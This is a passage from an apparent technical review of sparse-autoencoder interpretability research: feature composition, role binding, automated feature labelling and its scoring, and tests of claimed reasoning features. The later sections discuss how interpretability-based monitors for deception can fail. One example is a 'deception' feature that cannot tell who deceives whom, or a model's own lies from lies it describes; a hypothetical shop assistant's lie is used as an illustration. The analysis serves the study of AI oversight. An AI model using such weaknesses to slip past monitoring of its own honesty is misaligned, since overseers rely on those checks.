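Nobody knows the original features of a real language model, so Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes, most of them trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error, which should fall if a feature supplies missing information and rise if it duplicates existing features.

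In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in an SAE half that size. One of these responded to "make sure". Among the features that did have a match, some resembled several of the smaller SAE's features at once, as we would expect if they were combinations. For example, a feature halfway between "blue" and "square" has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each.

Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of another SAE's 49,152 features. It had to rebuild each direction from a dictionary of only 2,304 parts, using about four at a time. The parts had readable descriptions:

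| Feature | Some of its parts |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists; famous people; astronomy; German; electricity; words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | sports; sports leagues; Ireland; words starting with R |
| Android operating system | mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Replacing the parts with those features made the reconstruction only slightly worse. This is good evidence that many features in the large dictionary overlap with combinations of broader ones.

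The parts for Einstein and rugby include spelling as well as meaning. A feature's direction can contain some of both, so the feature can stand partly for a string and partly for a concept. This fits Grindrod's suggestion that each feature may stand for only part of a word's meaning.

But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the features' directions. "Famous German scientist" also describes Max Planck, so the unexplained variance may include whatever is specific to Einstein. In a separate test, a language model read descriptions of a feature's parts and picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random features, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough.

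"Einstein" is also a name, so its meaning doesn't follow from its parts the way the meaning of "red triangle" does. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found examples closer to ordinary composition by looking for groups of features that were often active on the same token. One group in Gemma 2 2B responded to "of" in expressions of quantity. A central feature was active in every case, and others were active for "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "some of" and "all of" features were both active on "many of", where the "some of" feature was stronger, and on "almost all of", where the "all of" feature was stronger. The dictionary therefore represented intermediate quantities by mixing features in different proportions, without a separate feature for each phrase.

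A feature's role in such a group can be hard to see from its own examples. In GPT-2 small, Clarke and colleagues found seven features for the days of the week and an eighth that looked like a second feature for Tuesday. When the eighth feature was active together with the feature for another day, it marked a token with no space before it, such as "Friday" directly after a bracket or line break. A label based on the eighth feature's strongest examples would be "Tuesday", which leaves out this role.

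These are selected examples, and most features did not belong to such a group after the researchers removed weak connections. The groups became smaller and less common in wider SAEs. A sparser SAE for the same layer of Gemma had a similar group for quantities, but with more distinct categories. Both findings fit the sparsity penalty argument, because a larger dictionary has more room for specific features and greater sparsity favors their use.

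### Whether a noun keeps its features after an adjective

If an SAE represents phrases additively, "yellow shovel" should keep the features for "shovel" and gain some for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026) tested this with sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". They built 200 sequences of this kind, adding up to five adjectives to each noun, and always compared the features active on the noun itself.

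The experiments used eight language models, from GPT-2 small and Gemma 3 270M to Gemma 3 27B, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 262,000 features. Adding adjectives to a noun typically deactivated 20–60% of the features that were active on the noun alone. With one adjective, the loss reached about 50% in the deeper layers. Further adjectives increased the loss, but the first usually had the largest effect.

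Using an SAE doesn't inevitably cause this instability. In artificial data that the researchers made by adding known directions, a sufficiently large SAE mostly behaved as the additive account predicts. The features for a combined input usually overlapped with those for its parts by 0.8 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Real activations, or SAEs trained on them, must differ in some way from the artificial case.

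Bolik and colleagues considered several explanations:

- **Features already used in earlier layers.** In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost features had been active earlier in the model's processing of the longer phrase. The model may have had the information and then changed how it represented it.
- **Small changes in strength.** Most of those features had scores near zero on the noun, not strongly negative ones. A feature that drops just below its threshold counts as lost, although its score may have changed only slightly.
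- **Interference.** When the researchers added random mixtures of SAE directions to the plain noun's activation, some layers lost a similar share of features. But the losses didn't follow the same pattern across layers as those caused by real adjectives.
- **Absorption.** A feature for yellow tools might take over from a general feature for tools. The researchers doubt that this is the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, had similar losses. However, all their Matryoshka SAEs were for Gemma models and all the others were for different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

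The count also includes every feature active on the noun, whatever it responds to. In "This is a shovel", a feature for nouns directly after "a" should become inactive when "yellow" is added before "shovel", which would help explain why the first adjective has the largest effect. The GPT-2 result is also hard to interpret because its SAEs have a fixed number of active features, so any new feature for the adjective must displace an old one.

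The result is therefore weak evidence that the model loses the information that a yellow shovel is a shovel, and stronger evidence against reading the active features as a complete list of the object's properties. A monitor that relies on one feature for "shovel" could miss the object because the text also describes its colour.

The additive prediction is also reasonable only for some adjectives. A yellow shovel is yellow and a shovel, but a fake diamond is not a diamond. If a feature for real diamonds became inactive after "fake", the dictionary would represent the phrase correctly. A test of composition needs both kinds of phrases, with separate predictions for each.

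### Who bit whom

Even a perfectly stable additive encoding would fail on some sentences. If a model represented a sentence by adding one direction for each word, the two sentences about biting would have the same vector:

$$v_{\text{dog}} + v_{\text{bites}} + v_{\text{man}} = v_{\text{man}} + v_{\text{bites}} + v_{\text{dog}}$$

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, make the same point with the example of a duck sitting on a capybara and a capybara sitting on a duck. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had already argued in 1988 that neural networks are inherently limited in representing relations that have a direction, and many of the replies proposed ways to bind each thing to its role.

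Language models can use word order, and they compute a separate activation for each token. By the end of "Dog bites man", the model has processed enough text to determine which one is biting. But a researcher who collects the active features from the whole sentence into one list discards their order. The features for dogs, men and biting could be on the list for either "Dog bites man" or "Man bites dog".

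One way to keep the roles apart is to transform each word's vector before adding it. If $x$ is the vector for the biter and $y$ the vector for the one bitten, the sum could be

$$r = Ax + By$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two fixed matrices. Swapping the dog and the man now changes the result. Wattenberg and Viégas predict that an SAE trained on such sums would learn two features for each word, one for each role. They call these "echo" features, because they represent the same concept in different directions.

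Multiplying the two vectors would also preserve the roles, but could lead to a separate feature for every pair. For 10,000 nouns, that would be 100 million features instead of 20,000, and most pairs would be too rare for an SAE to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas suspect that something similar explains some of the features in Bricken and colleagues' work. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for prepositions in scientific texts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general.

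Echo features could mislead someone who relies on a single feature, because that feature might be active when a concept fills one role and inactive when the same concept fills another. Two echoes could also affect the model's output differently, so the one that best detects a concept might not be the best for steering. These are theoretical predictions, and Wattenberg and Viégas call for experiments to test them.

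### Tensor product representations

A tensor product representation is a more general way to bind words to roles. Each word (the "filler") has a vector, and so does each role. To bind them, we multiply every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid of products. The sum of these grids represents the sentence.

For a small example, let the vector for "dog" be (1, 0) and the vector for "man" be (0, 1). Let the biter's role be (1, 0) and the role of the one bitten be (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "Dog bites man" is

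$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and "Man bites dog" is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows stand for the dog and the man, and the columns for the biter and the one bitten. To find the biter, we multiply the grid by the column vector (1, 0), which picks out the first column. This step, called unbinding, gives (1, 0), or "dog", for the first sentence and (0, 1), or "man", for the second. With longer vectors, similar words can have similar numbers, so "wolf" as the biter would be close to "dog" as the biter.

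Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, show how to derive SAE features from such a grid. A feature for "dog as biter" unbinds the biter, then takes the dot product of the result with the vector for "dog". In the example, the feature is 1 for "Dog bites man" and 0 for "Man bites dog". Zhang and McCoy assume that the model produces its real activations by flattening the grid into a list of numbers and applying a linear transformation. Their method approximately reverses that transformation before unbinding. All these steps are linear, so a single row of an SAE's encoder can do them at once.

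They tested this on 29,645 sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student", built from 77 occupations and 5 verbs. Three of the six models generate text, and for these they took the activation at the final full stop. The other three turn a whole sentence into one vector for purposes such as search. From each model's fitted grid, they derived 159 features: one for each occupation as subject, one for each occupation as object, and one for each verb.

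The table compares these with two kinds of trained SAE, with results averaged over the six models. R² is the share of the variation that the SAE reconstructs. Quality is the chance that a feature is more active on a random sentence containing its word in the right role than on one without it, so guessing would score 50%.

| SAE | R² | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, trained without labels | 0.98 | 89% |
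| Trained with labels for words and roles | 0.98 | 99% |
| Derived from tensor products | 0.96 | 99% |

The derived features therefore do almost as well as features trained for the purpose. The TopK SAEs had between 1,024 and 4,096 features for only 159 word–role pairs, and every feature counted towards the average, so the lower quality of their features doesn't necessarily mean that the dictionary lacked a good feature for some roles.

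An SAE receives the activation it has to rebuild, so its reconstruction figures are easy to overestimate. A harder test is to predict the activation from the words and their roles alone. Tensor products achieved an R² of at least 0.90 on this test for the sentence-embedding models. For the three models that generate text, R² was only 0.64–0.74, so a substantial part of their activations came from something else.

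Another test supports the idea that a word has related representations in different roles. Zhang and McCoy removed every training sentence with certain nouns, such as "professor", as the subject, and every sentence with certain others, such as "engineer", as the object. The fitted tensor products still predicted the embedding models' vectors for the missing combinations, with an average R² of 0.95, compared with 0.97 for familiar ones. A list of unrelated word–role pairs could not make predictions for a pair it did not include.

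The structure also seems to affect what text-generating models do. Zhang and McCoy gave them prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the right continuation is "actor". They then changed the actor to a linguist in the models' activations, either by copying an activation from a prompt about a linguist or by using the difference that the tensor product predicted. The two methods had nearly identical effects on the models' answers across layers and token positions.

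### What a dictionary would need

The main limit of these results is the fixed sentence pattern. The subject is always the second word and always the one who acts, so a feature for "linguist as subject" might just respond to "linguist" as the first noun. Passive sentences would distinguish a feature for the one who acts from a feature for the first noun. A feature for the dog as biter should be active on "The man was bitten by the dog" and inactive on "The dog was bitten by the man", while a feature for the dog as first noun would do the opposite.

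Researchers would also have to choose the right token. At "dog" in "The dog bit the man", a left-to-right model hasn't yet processed the words that show whether the dog bites or is bitten. A feature that represents the dog's role would therefore have to be active on a later token, such as the full stop.

Features for words in roles, such as "dog as biter", would be enough for a sentence about one event, but not for a sentence about two. "The dog bit the man and the cat bit the boy" would activate the same four features as "The dog bit the boy and the cat bit the man". Similarly, if the dictionary only has features for colours and shapes, a red triangle beside a blue square would activate the same features as a blue triangle beside a red square. To distinguish these cases, the dictionary would need to record which parts belong together.

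A dictionary could have a feature for each combination, such as "dog bites man", but the number of features would grow quickly. It could also have separate roles for the first and second events, which would multiply the number of echo features. Nested sentences would need still more roles, as in "The dog that bit the man chased the cat", where the dog takes part in two events.

Language models may link related tokens in a way that is difficult for an SAE to detect. Wattenberg and Viégas describe work by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt suggesting that models give these tokens matching "ID" vectors, much as a database uses the same number to link two records. The vectors only have to match each other, so they could differ from one text to the next. An SAE learns directions that recur across many texts, so it might have no feature for such a link even if the model uses it.

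The features could then correctly represent everyone in a sentence and what happened, but not who did it to whom. For example, a feature labelled "deception" might be active on both "The broker deceived the auditor" and "The auditor deceived the broker", without indicating who the deceiver is. To detect a model's own lies, a monitor would also need to distinguish them from lies the model is only describing.

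## How features get their labels and how a label can be tested

A label such as "deception" is usually a language model's summary of a few dozen short extracts that activated the feature. A dictionary may have millions of features, so researchers rarely check the labels by hand, and a language model usually scores them too. A label that names a meaning can score well even when the feature responds to a string or a topic instead.

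### From activations to a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write and score labels for the neurons of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper version for SAE features:

1. Run the language model and its SAE over a large sample of text, in this case 10 million tokens, and record where each feature is active.
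2. Show another language model 40 extracts that activate the feature, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed. Ask it for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give a language model the description without the extracts, and test whether it can tell new texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.

Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200. In one example, the extracts included "circle back", "forced to retreat" and "will return to", and the label described words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. No single string could explain all these extracts, so the label is at least plausible.

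The instructions tell the labelling model to summarise patterns instead of giving examples of important tokens, to be concise, and not to list several possible explanations. These rules make labels readable but discourage accurate labels for some features, because the best description of a string detector is the string itself, and a polysemantic feature needs a list.

The labelling model also works only from its extracts. Paulo and colleagues use 32-token extracts and expect their method to miss features that depend on longer contexts. Rare features may have no extracts. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% per layer were never active in the sample. On text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%, so the choice of corpus affects which features get a label.

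### How labels are scored

Researchers have several ways to score a label:

| Method | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Simulation | How well a language model with the label can predict the feature's activation on each token |
| Detection | Whether it can pick out the texts that activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | Whether it can tell if the correct tokens are marked in a text |
| Surprisal | Whether the label makes activating texts easier to predict than other texts |
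| Embedding | Whether activating texts are more similar to the label than other texts are |
| Intervention | Whether the label fits what the model writes when researchers change the feature |

Detection and fuzzing catch different errors. Suppose a feature is active on "the" only in mathematics, and its label is "the word 'the'". The label would do well on fuzzing, because it identifies the right token in each extract. It would do badly on detection, because most other texts also contain "the".

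The scoring methods agree only partly. Across 600 features, Paulo and colleagues found that simulation scores had a correlation of 0.70 with fuzzing scores, 0.44 with detection scores and 0.20 with surprisal scores. An "interpretability score" therefore means little unless we know which method produced it.

When OpenAI announced the GPT-2 work, it acknowledged that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) then tested the labels and found high error rates even among those with the most confident scores. The labelled neurons also had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts in their labels.

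SAE features score much better than neurons, but this isn't necessarily because they capture more meaningful concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports interpretability scores of 0.90 for trained SAEs and 0.87 for random baselines. Paulo and colleagues found a much larger gap between trained and randomly initialised SAEs, so the size of the gap depends on the kind of baseline. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* describes a more basic problem. A low score can come from a bad label for a clear feature or a good label for an unclear one, and the score doesn't show which.

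### How a label can overstate

Labels based only on a feature's strongest examples tend to be too specific. Paulo and colleagues found that such labels were concise and described those examples well, but were less accurate for weaker activations. Sampling examples evenly across the range of activations can instead produce a label too broad to be useful. If labels are scored only on the strongest examples, a label that is too specific will still get a high score.

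A label can also name the topic of the extracts when the feature responds to something narrower. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), another labelling method, tries to prevent this with rules for the language model that judges features. The judge must not reward a label that describes only the topic of the whole sentence, and it must reject a feature if the marked words have unrelated meanings, even when their contexts look similar. These rules should remove some misleading labels, but they require the evidence to be close to the marked words, so a feature for a behaviour that extends over a paragraph might fail even with a correct label.

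A third problem is that extracts show the text before an activation but not how the feature affects the output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection.

Some labelling methods do use the model's output. One version of the prompt from EleutherAI, Paulo and colleagues' research group, includes the tokens that a feature makes more likely. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues argue that a description should cover both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output. They found that output-based labels were especially useful for steering. But their methods describe a feature through tokens in the model's vocabulary, so the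 methods may work poorly for features that are hard to express in words, such as one for a position in the text.

### Reading a feature from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, leave out the extracts and the labelling model entirely. They compare a feature's weights with the language model's own weights. If $e_i$ is the encoder pattern for feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction in the decoder, they calculate two scores for every token in the vocabulary:

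$$\ell_{\text{in}} = E\,e_i \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{out}} = U\,\mathrm{norm}(d_i)$$

Each row of $E$ is the vector the model starts with for one token, and each row of $U$ is the vector it uses to score that token as the next token. The function norm is the rescaling the model applies before this scoring step. High values of $\ell_{\text{in}}$ suggest which tokens activate the feature, and high values of $\ell_{\text{out}}$ show which tokens it promotes, as in the logit lens.

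Liu and Deng call a feature "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if a few tokens stand out from the rest. With output scores, an average of 24% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median for one layer, so about half of that layer's features were bound to pass each condition. If the three conditions were independent, 12.5% would pass them all, and if they always agreed, 50% would.

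The name "semantic" also overstates what some of these features capture. Among the examples that passed, one feature covers "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", and another covers "your" and its translations. Both look like meanings. But a third has "Ex", "EX", "exh" and "EXC" as its top tokens, which have little in common except their spelling. A fourth combines "trusted" with "distrust" and "mistrust", so it seems to follow the root or the topic of trust. The method finds features with a coherent set of tokens, whether the tokens share a meaning or only a spelling.

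The causal evidence is stronger. Liu and Deng removed each selected feature from the text that activated it most and measured the change in the score for its top token. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, this change was larger than the change from removing a comparable feature that had failed the conditions. The median change was 0.8–7.1 for the selected features and 0.02–0.13 for the others. This confirms that the weights predict an effect on the output, though only in the text where the feature is strongest.

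In both Gemma models, the share of "semantic" features was high in the first and last layers and lower in the middle. Liu and Deng found that many features, especially in the middle layers, instead affect attention, a role that a label based on extracts would not reveal. Attention controls how much information moves between two tokens by comparing a "query" vector from one with a "key" vector from the other. Going by the median in each test, removing a feature identified from the weights as important for a query changed the attention it was expected to affect at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable feature.

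Karne and others found that the middle layers also have the most overlap between translations, so a low share of "semantic" features there is poor evidence that the features have no meaning. It may show only that their meanings don't correspond to a short list of tokens.

### Testing a label against close cases

Most labels would face a harder test if the scoring used better negative examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature labeled "backtracking" is active on every "wait". The test uses 100 texts that activate the feature, 90 of which involve backtracking, and 100 random texts that contain neither backtracking nor "wait". A scoring model that applies the label perfectly gets 90 of the activating texts and all 100 random texts right, for a score of 95%. If we replace the random texts with 100 that backtrack without using "wait", the feature is inactive on all of them, but the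 scoring model predicts that it is active. The score falls to 90 out of 200, or 45%.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for difficult cases by choosing sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. They report that this reveals biases in existing methods and that labels tend to be too broad. They also allow a label to have several components, which suits polysemantic features better than a single phrase. They revise each label step by step through a tree of alternatives.

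OpenAI had already raised scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise its labels after seeing how the neurons responded. *Automating interpretability with agents* includes among its criteria for a correct label that it survive attempts to find counterexamples and that it cover most of the feature's activations in a sentence or two. A revised label can be more accurate but much less interesting than the original; for example, "backtracking" might become "the word 'wait'".

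### Candidate features for reasoning

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, by Ma, Liang and colleagues, applies this approach to features that researchers had described as representing reasoning. They require such a feature to be much more active on reasoning than on other text. It must also pass a discrimination test, by staying inactive on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and an invariance test, by staying active when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the logic.

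They chose candidates by contrast, the usual method in earlier work. One collection of reasoning texts had 1,000 difficult mathematics problems with worked solutions, and another had 6,000 questions on varied subjects with written-out reasoning. The comparison texts came from the Pile, a large collection of general text. From each source they took 1,000 extracts of at most 64 tokens and recorded a feature's highest activation in each. They ranked features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group:

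$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

The top 100 features in each main configuration had an average $d$ between 0.68 and 1.04, so they distinguished the two kinds of text. But worked solutions differ from general text in many ways besides reasoning, including subject, style and the use of "I", so a feature for mathematics or first-person narration could rank highly.

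The two collections also produced different candidates. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. We would expect a general reasoning feature to appear on both, so most of the candidates probably reflect something particular to one collection.

### Inserting the tokens without the reasoning

Ma, Liang and colleagues then found the tokens that most activated each candidate feature and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. In the simplest versions, they put three tokens into a 64-token extract, at the start, spread through the text or in place of other words. Other versions used pairs or triples of tokens, or included some of the words that usually came before the tokens. They compared 500 altered extracts with 500 unaltered ones and classified each feature by the version with the largest effect.

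They counted $d \geq 0.8$ as a large effect, 0.5–0.8 as medium and 0.2–0.5 as small. This table combines the layers and collections for each model:

| Model | Large effect (%) | Medium (%) | Small (%) | Little or none (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.2 | 12.3 | 17.5 | 17.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.3 | 11.2 | 18.5 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35.5 | 13.0 | 19.5 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 17.5 | 26.0 | 25.0 |
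| Gemma 2 9B | 6.7 | 6.2 | 31.5 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 | 50.5 |

According to the abstract, 45–90% of candidates responded to the inserted tokens across 22 configurations. That range comes from only the 14 main configurations, which cover the first three models in the table. The range across all 22 is 43–96%.

The headline figure includes effects that may be very small. If activations followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.2 would mean that a random altered extract activated the feature more than a random unaltered one 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. For a $d$ of 0.8, it would be 71%. Counting only large effects, the main configurations range from 23 to 66 features out of 100. Many features therefore still respond strongly to a few words, but this doesn't hold for Gemma 2, where no more than 8% of features showed large effects.

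Using the strongest of eight kinds of insertion also favours a positive result, although random variation can't explain much of it. With 500 extracts in each group, a feature that didn't respond would rarely reach a $d$ of 0.2 by chance, and even with eight attempts we would expect less than one false positive per 100 features. The larger concern is that the method shows what can activate a feature under the most favourable conditions. In one configuration they examined closely, adding tokens at the start worked best for about 70% of features. When "wait" comes at the start, the model has no earlier text to show that the word isn't part of a chain of reasoning.

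The size of the activations gives a mixed picture for the same configuration, layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B on the mathematics problems:

| Text | Mean activation | Median activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 416.5 | 26.2 |
| Ordinary with inserted tokens | 549.8 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning | 558.3 | 144.2 |

Ma, Liang and colleagues emphasise that the inserted tokens raise the mean almost to the level for reasoning, but the median rises only about a third of the way. A few very active features can dominate the mean, so the inserted tokens don't reproduce the typical response to reasoning here. Of the main configurations, this one also had the fewest candidates that responded to the tokens.

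Running the same test on features that nobody connects with reasoning would also help. Almost any feature should respond somewhat when researchers insert the tokens that activate it most, so without this comparison we can't tell whether the candidate reasoning features depend unusually strongly on tokens.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Features that barely respond to inserted tokens might still represent reasoning. To test them, Ma, Liang and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and some of the reasoning texts that activated it. Gemini suggested what the feature detected, then wrote two kinds of counterexample: non-reasoning text that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not.

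A text without reasoning counted as a success only if it activated the feature more than half as strongly as the strongest reasoning text. A paraphrase counted only if it activated the feature less than 5% as strongly as that same text. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had three successes of each kind. It then judged the feature based on all the results.

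None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations passed, nor did any of the 126 tested in the other configurations. Gemini was highly confident about 236 of the 248.

Feature 13118 in Gemma 3 4B, for example, was active on reasoning that divided a problem into parts, such as multiplying 63 by 4 and then by 100. It was also strongly active on advice about wrapping fragile plates "separately" and cushioning cups "individually", but nearly inactive on paraphrases of the calculations. The feature apparently responds to the language of handling things one at a time, whether or not anyone is solving a problem.

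Other cases are less convincing. One of the texts "without reasoning" explains that hikers crossing a mountain pass need to follow a ridge and then cross a glacier. That describes a plan, and Wang and colleagues treat planning as a kind of reasoning. Some paraphrases also seem to remove the reasoning they should preserve. In one original, the writer works out that a problem about stickers calls for subtraction, while the paraphrase just presents the solution. A feature for working something out could correctly be active on the original and inactive on the paraphrase.

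A persistent adversary may also be able to defeat any feature, even a fairly reliable one. Suppose a feature has a 5% chance of responding wrongly to each of Gemini's texts, independently of the others. The chance of at least three errors on a given kind of text is about 1% after two rounds, when Gemini has written ten texts of each kind, and 46% after ten rounds, when it has written 50 of each.

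Most features failed much sooner. The paper reports that 75% of the searches finished within two rounds, which would be very unlikely for features with so few errors. This figure covers only 153 features instead of 248, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Still, the figure suggests that persistence isn't the main reason for the failures.

The study needs a control, a feature that researchers have good reason to consider sound, such as one for text in Arabic script or, better, one for a more abstract property that researchers built into an artificial network. If the procedure rejected that feature too, its rejection of the reasoning features would be weak evidence against them. Ma, Liang and colleagues do not report such a control.

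Statistical methods can address part of the problem of repeated attempts. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes a test that lets researchers stop at any point without raising the rate of false positives, even across a large dictionary. The test checks whether removing a feature changes the model's behaviour, so researchers would need to adapt it to judge counterexamples. They would also still have to decide for themselves whether a text such as a plan for crossing a glacier counts as reasoning.

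### Why sparsity may favour a cue

Ma, Liang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might learn "wait" instead of backtracking. They describe the activation for a piece of reasoning as

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a cue that is always the same, such as a common word. The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. Its components along $m$ other directions are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $1/m$, so its expected squared length is 1 for any $m$.

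The dictionary is fixed. It contains exactly these $m + 1$ directions, all of length one and at right angles. The activations $z$ are whatever values minimise the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty:

$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Because the directions are at right angles, we can solve for each one separately. If the part of $h$ along a direction has size $x$, the best activation has size $x - \lambda/2$, or zero if $x$ is less than $\lambda/2$. The cue lies along one direction, so the penalty reduces it by $\lambda/2$ only once. The varied part consists of many small pieces, and the penalty sets most of them to zero.

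For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$. The cue and the varied part then contribute equally to the squared length of the activation, on average, and every piece smaller than 0.2 disappears:

| Directions in the varied part | Typical size of each piece | Squared length kept, cue | Squared length kept, varied part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 64% | 50% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 64% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 64% | 1.2% |
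| 400 | 0.05 | 64% | 0.0006% |

The theorem gives an upper bound on the expected squared length that survives from the varied part:

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

This falls exponentially as $m$ grows. A similar result holds for TopK SAEs, which can use only $k$ features per input. With $k = 10$ and 1,000 directions, they can keep at most about 17% of the varied part on average.

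Unlike in absorption, no feature takes over another's direction here. Every direction has its own entry, but the varied part still disappears.

The assumptions limit how much this explains about real SAEs. A trained SAE learns its dictionary, and the entries need not be at right angles. If pieces of reasoning fell into recurring types, such as checking a result or considering a special case, the SAE could learn an entry for each type. The variation would then be concentrated in a few active features instead of spread over hundreds. The bell curve assumption rules this out because it makes every direction equally important and independent of the others.

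The theorem also doesn't establish that the stable part is a word. In the equations, $v_1$ is whatever stays the same across pieces of reasoning. If a language model had a constant direction for "this is reasoning", an SAE would keep it for the same reason that it would keep "wait". The theorem shows that sparsity favours stable content over varied content, but only experiments can show whether that content is a string or a meaning. Ma, Liang and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their tests, not as a full account of SAE training.

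### When many features carry the behaviour

Their experiments test one feature at a time, so they don't rule out that several features represent reasoning together, or that one feature combines a cue with part of the reasoning. They also cover only features chosen by contrast in ordinary token-level SAEs, whereas Wang and colleagues' chunk-level SAEs detected much of the backtracking that didn't use the usual words.

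Some evidence supports a joint representation. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) trained a small classifier on many features at once to predict whether a reasoning step was correct. Its accuracy was at least 10% higher than always guessing the more common answer. The SAE encoded whole steps, and the classifier was trained on labelled examples, so the result doesn't show that any feature has a clear meaning by itself.

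*The Culture Within* (2026) directly compares how well single features and groups of features predict a different behaviour, whether a model resists a cultural norm in its prompt. The best single feature scored 0.62 in a Llama model and 0.66 in a Gemma model. All the active features together scored 0.72 and 0.79, and the full activations scored 0.78 and 0.83. In these models, the decision was spread over many directions, and the SAEs lost some of the information.

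A feature can also predict a behaviour without controlling it. In a Qwen model, the same study found a feature that predicted resistance with a score of 0.83, but changing it altered only about 3% of answers. By that layer, many directions carried the response, and the feature mostly reflected it.

Large effects can be just as hard to interpret. When *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed three features that seemed to drive reasoning, the model almost stopped putting its final answers in the required box and used much less mathematical formatting. The features may represent reasoning and formatting together, or the intervention may have disrupted the model.

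Ma, Liang and colleagues' own steering test has the same problem. They strengthened each of three candidate features in Gemma 3 12B by twice its maximum activation and tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

| Accuracy (%) | No steering | Feature 1053 | Feature 0 | Feature 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| GPQA | 37.9 | 13.6 | 20.2 | 33.3 |

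The abstract describes the changes as minimal, but accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons, in some cases by more than half. A change this strong could disrupt reasoning regardless of what the feature represents. Separating a feature's specific effect from general disruption would require smaller changes, with changes of the same size in random directions as a control.

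## Whether a feature labelled deception detects lying

A feature labelled "deception" may activate on text about deception across paraphrases and languages without indicating whether a model is lying. A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, so a false statement is not a lie if the speaker believes it. A lie also need not contain words such as "deceive" or "secret", which can appear often in an honest newspaper report on a fraud trial.

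### What counts as a lie

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI model when a parcel left the warehouse, and the model answers "It left on Monday." Whether that is a lie depends on what the model's records show:

| Records show | What happened | Feature for talk of deceit | Feature for false statements | Feature for lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left on Monday | Left on Monday | Silent | Silent | Silent |
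| Left on Monday | Never left | Silent | Active | Silent |
| Never left | Never left | Silent | Active | Active |
| Never left | Left on Monday | Silent | Silent | Active |

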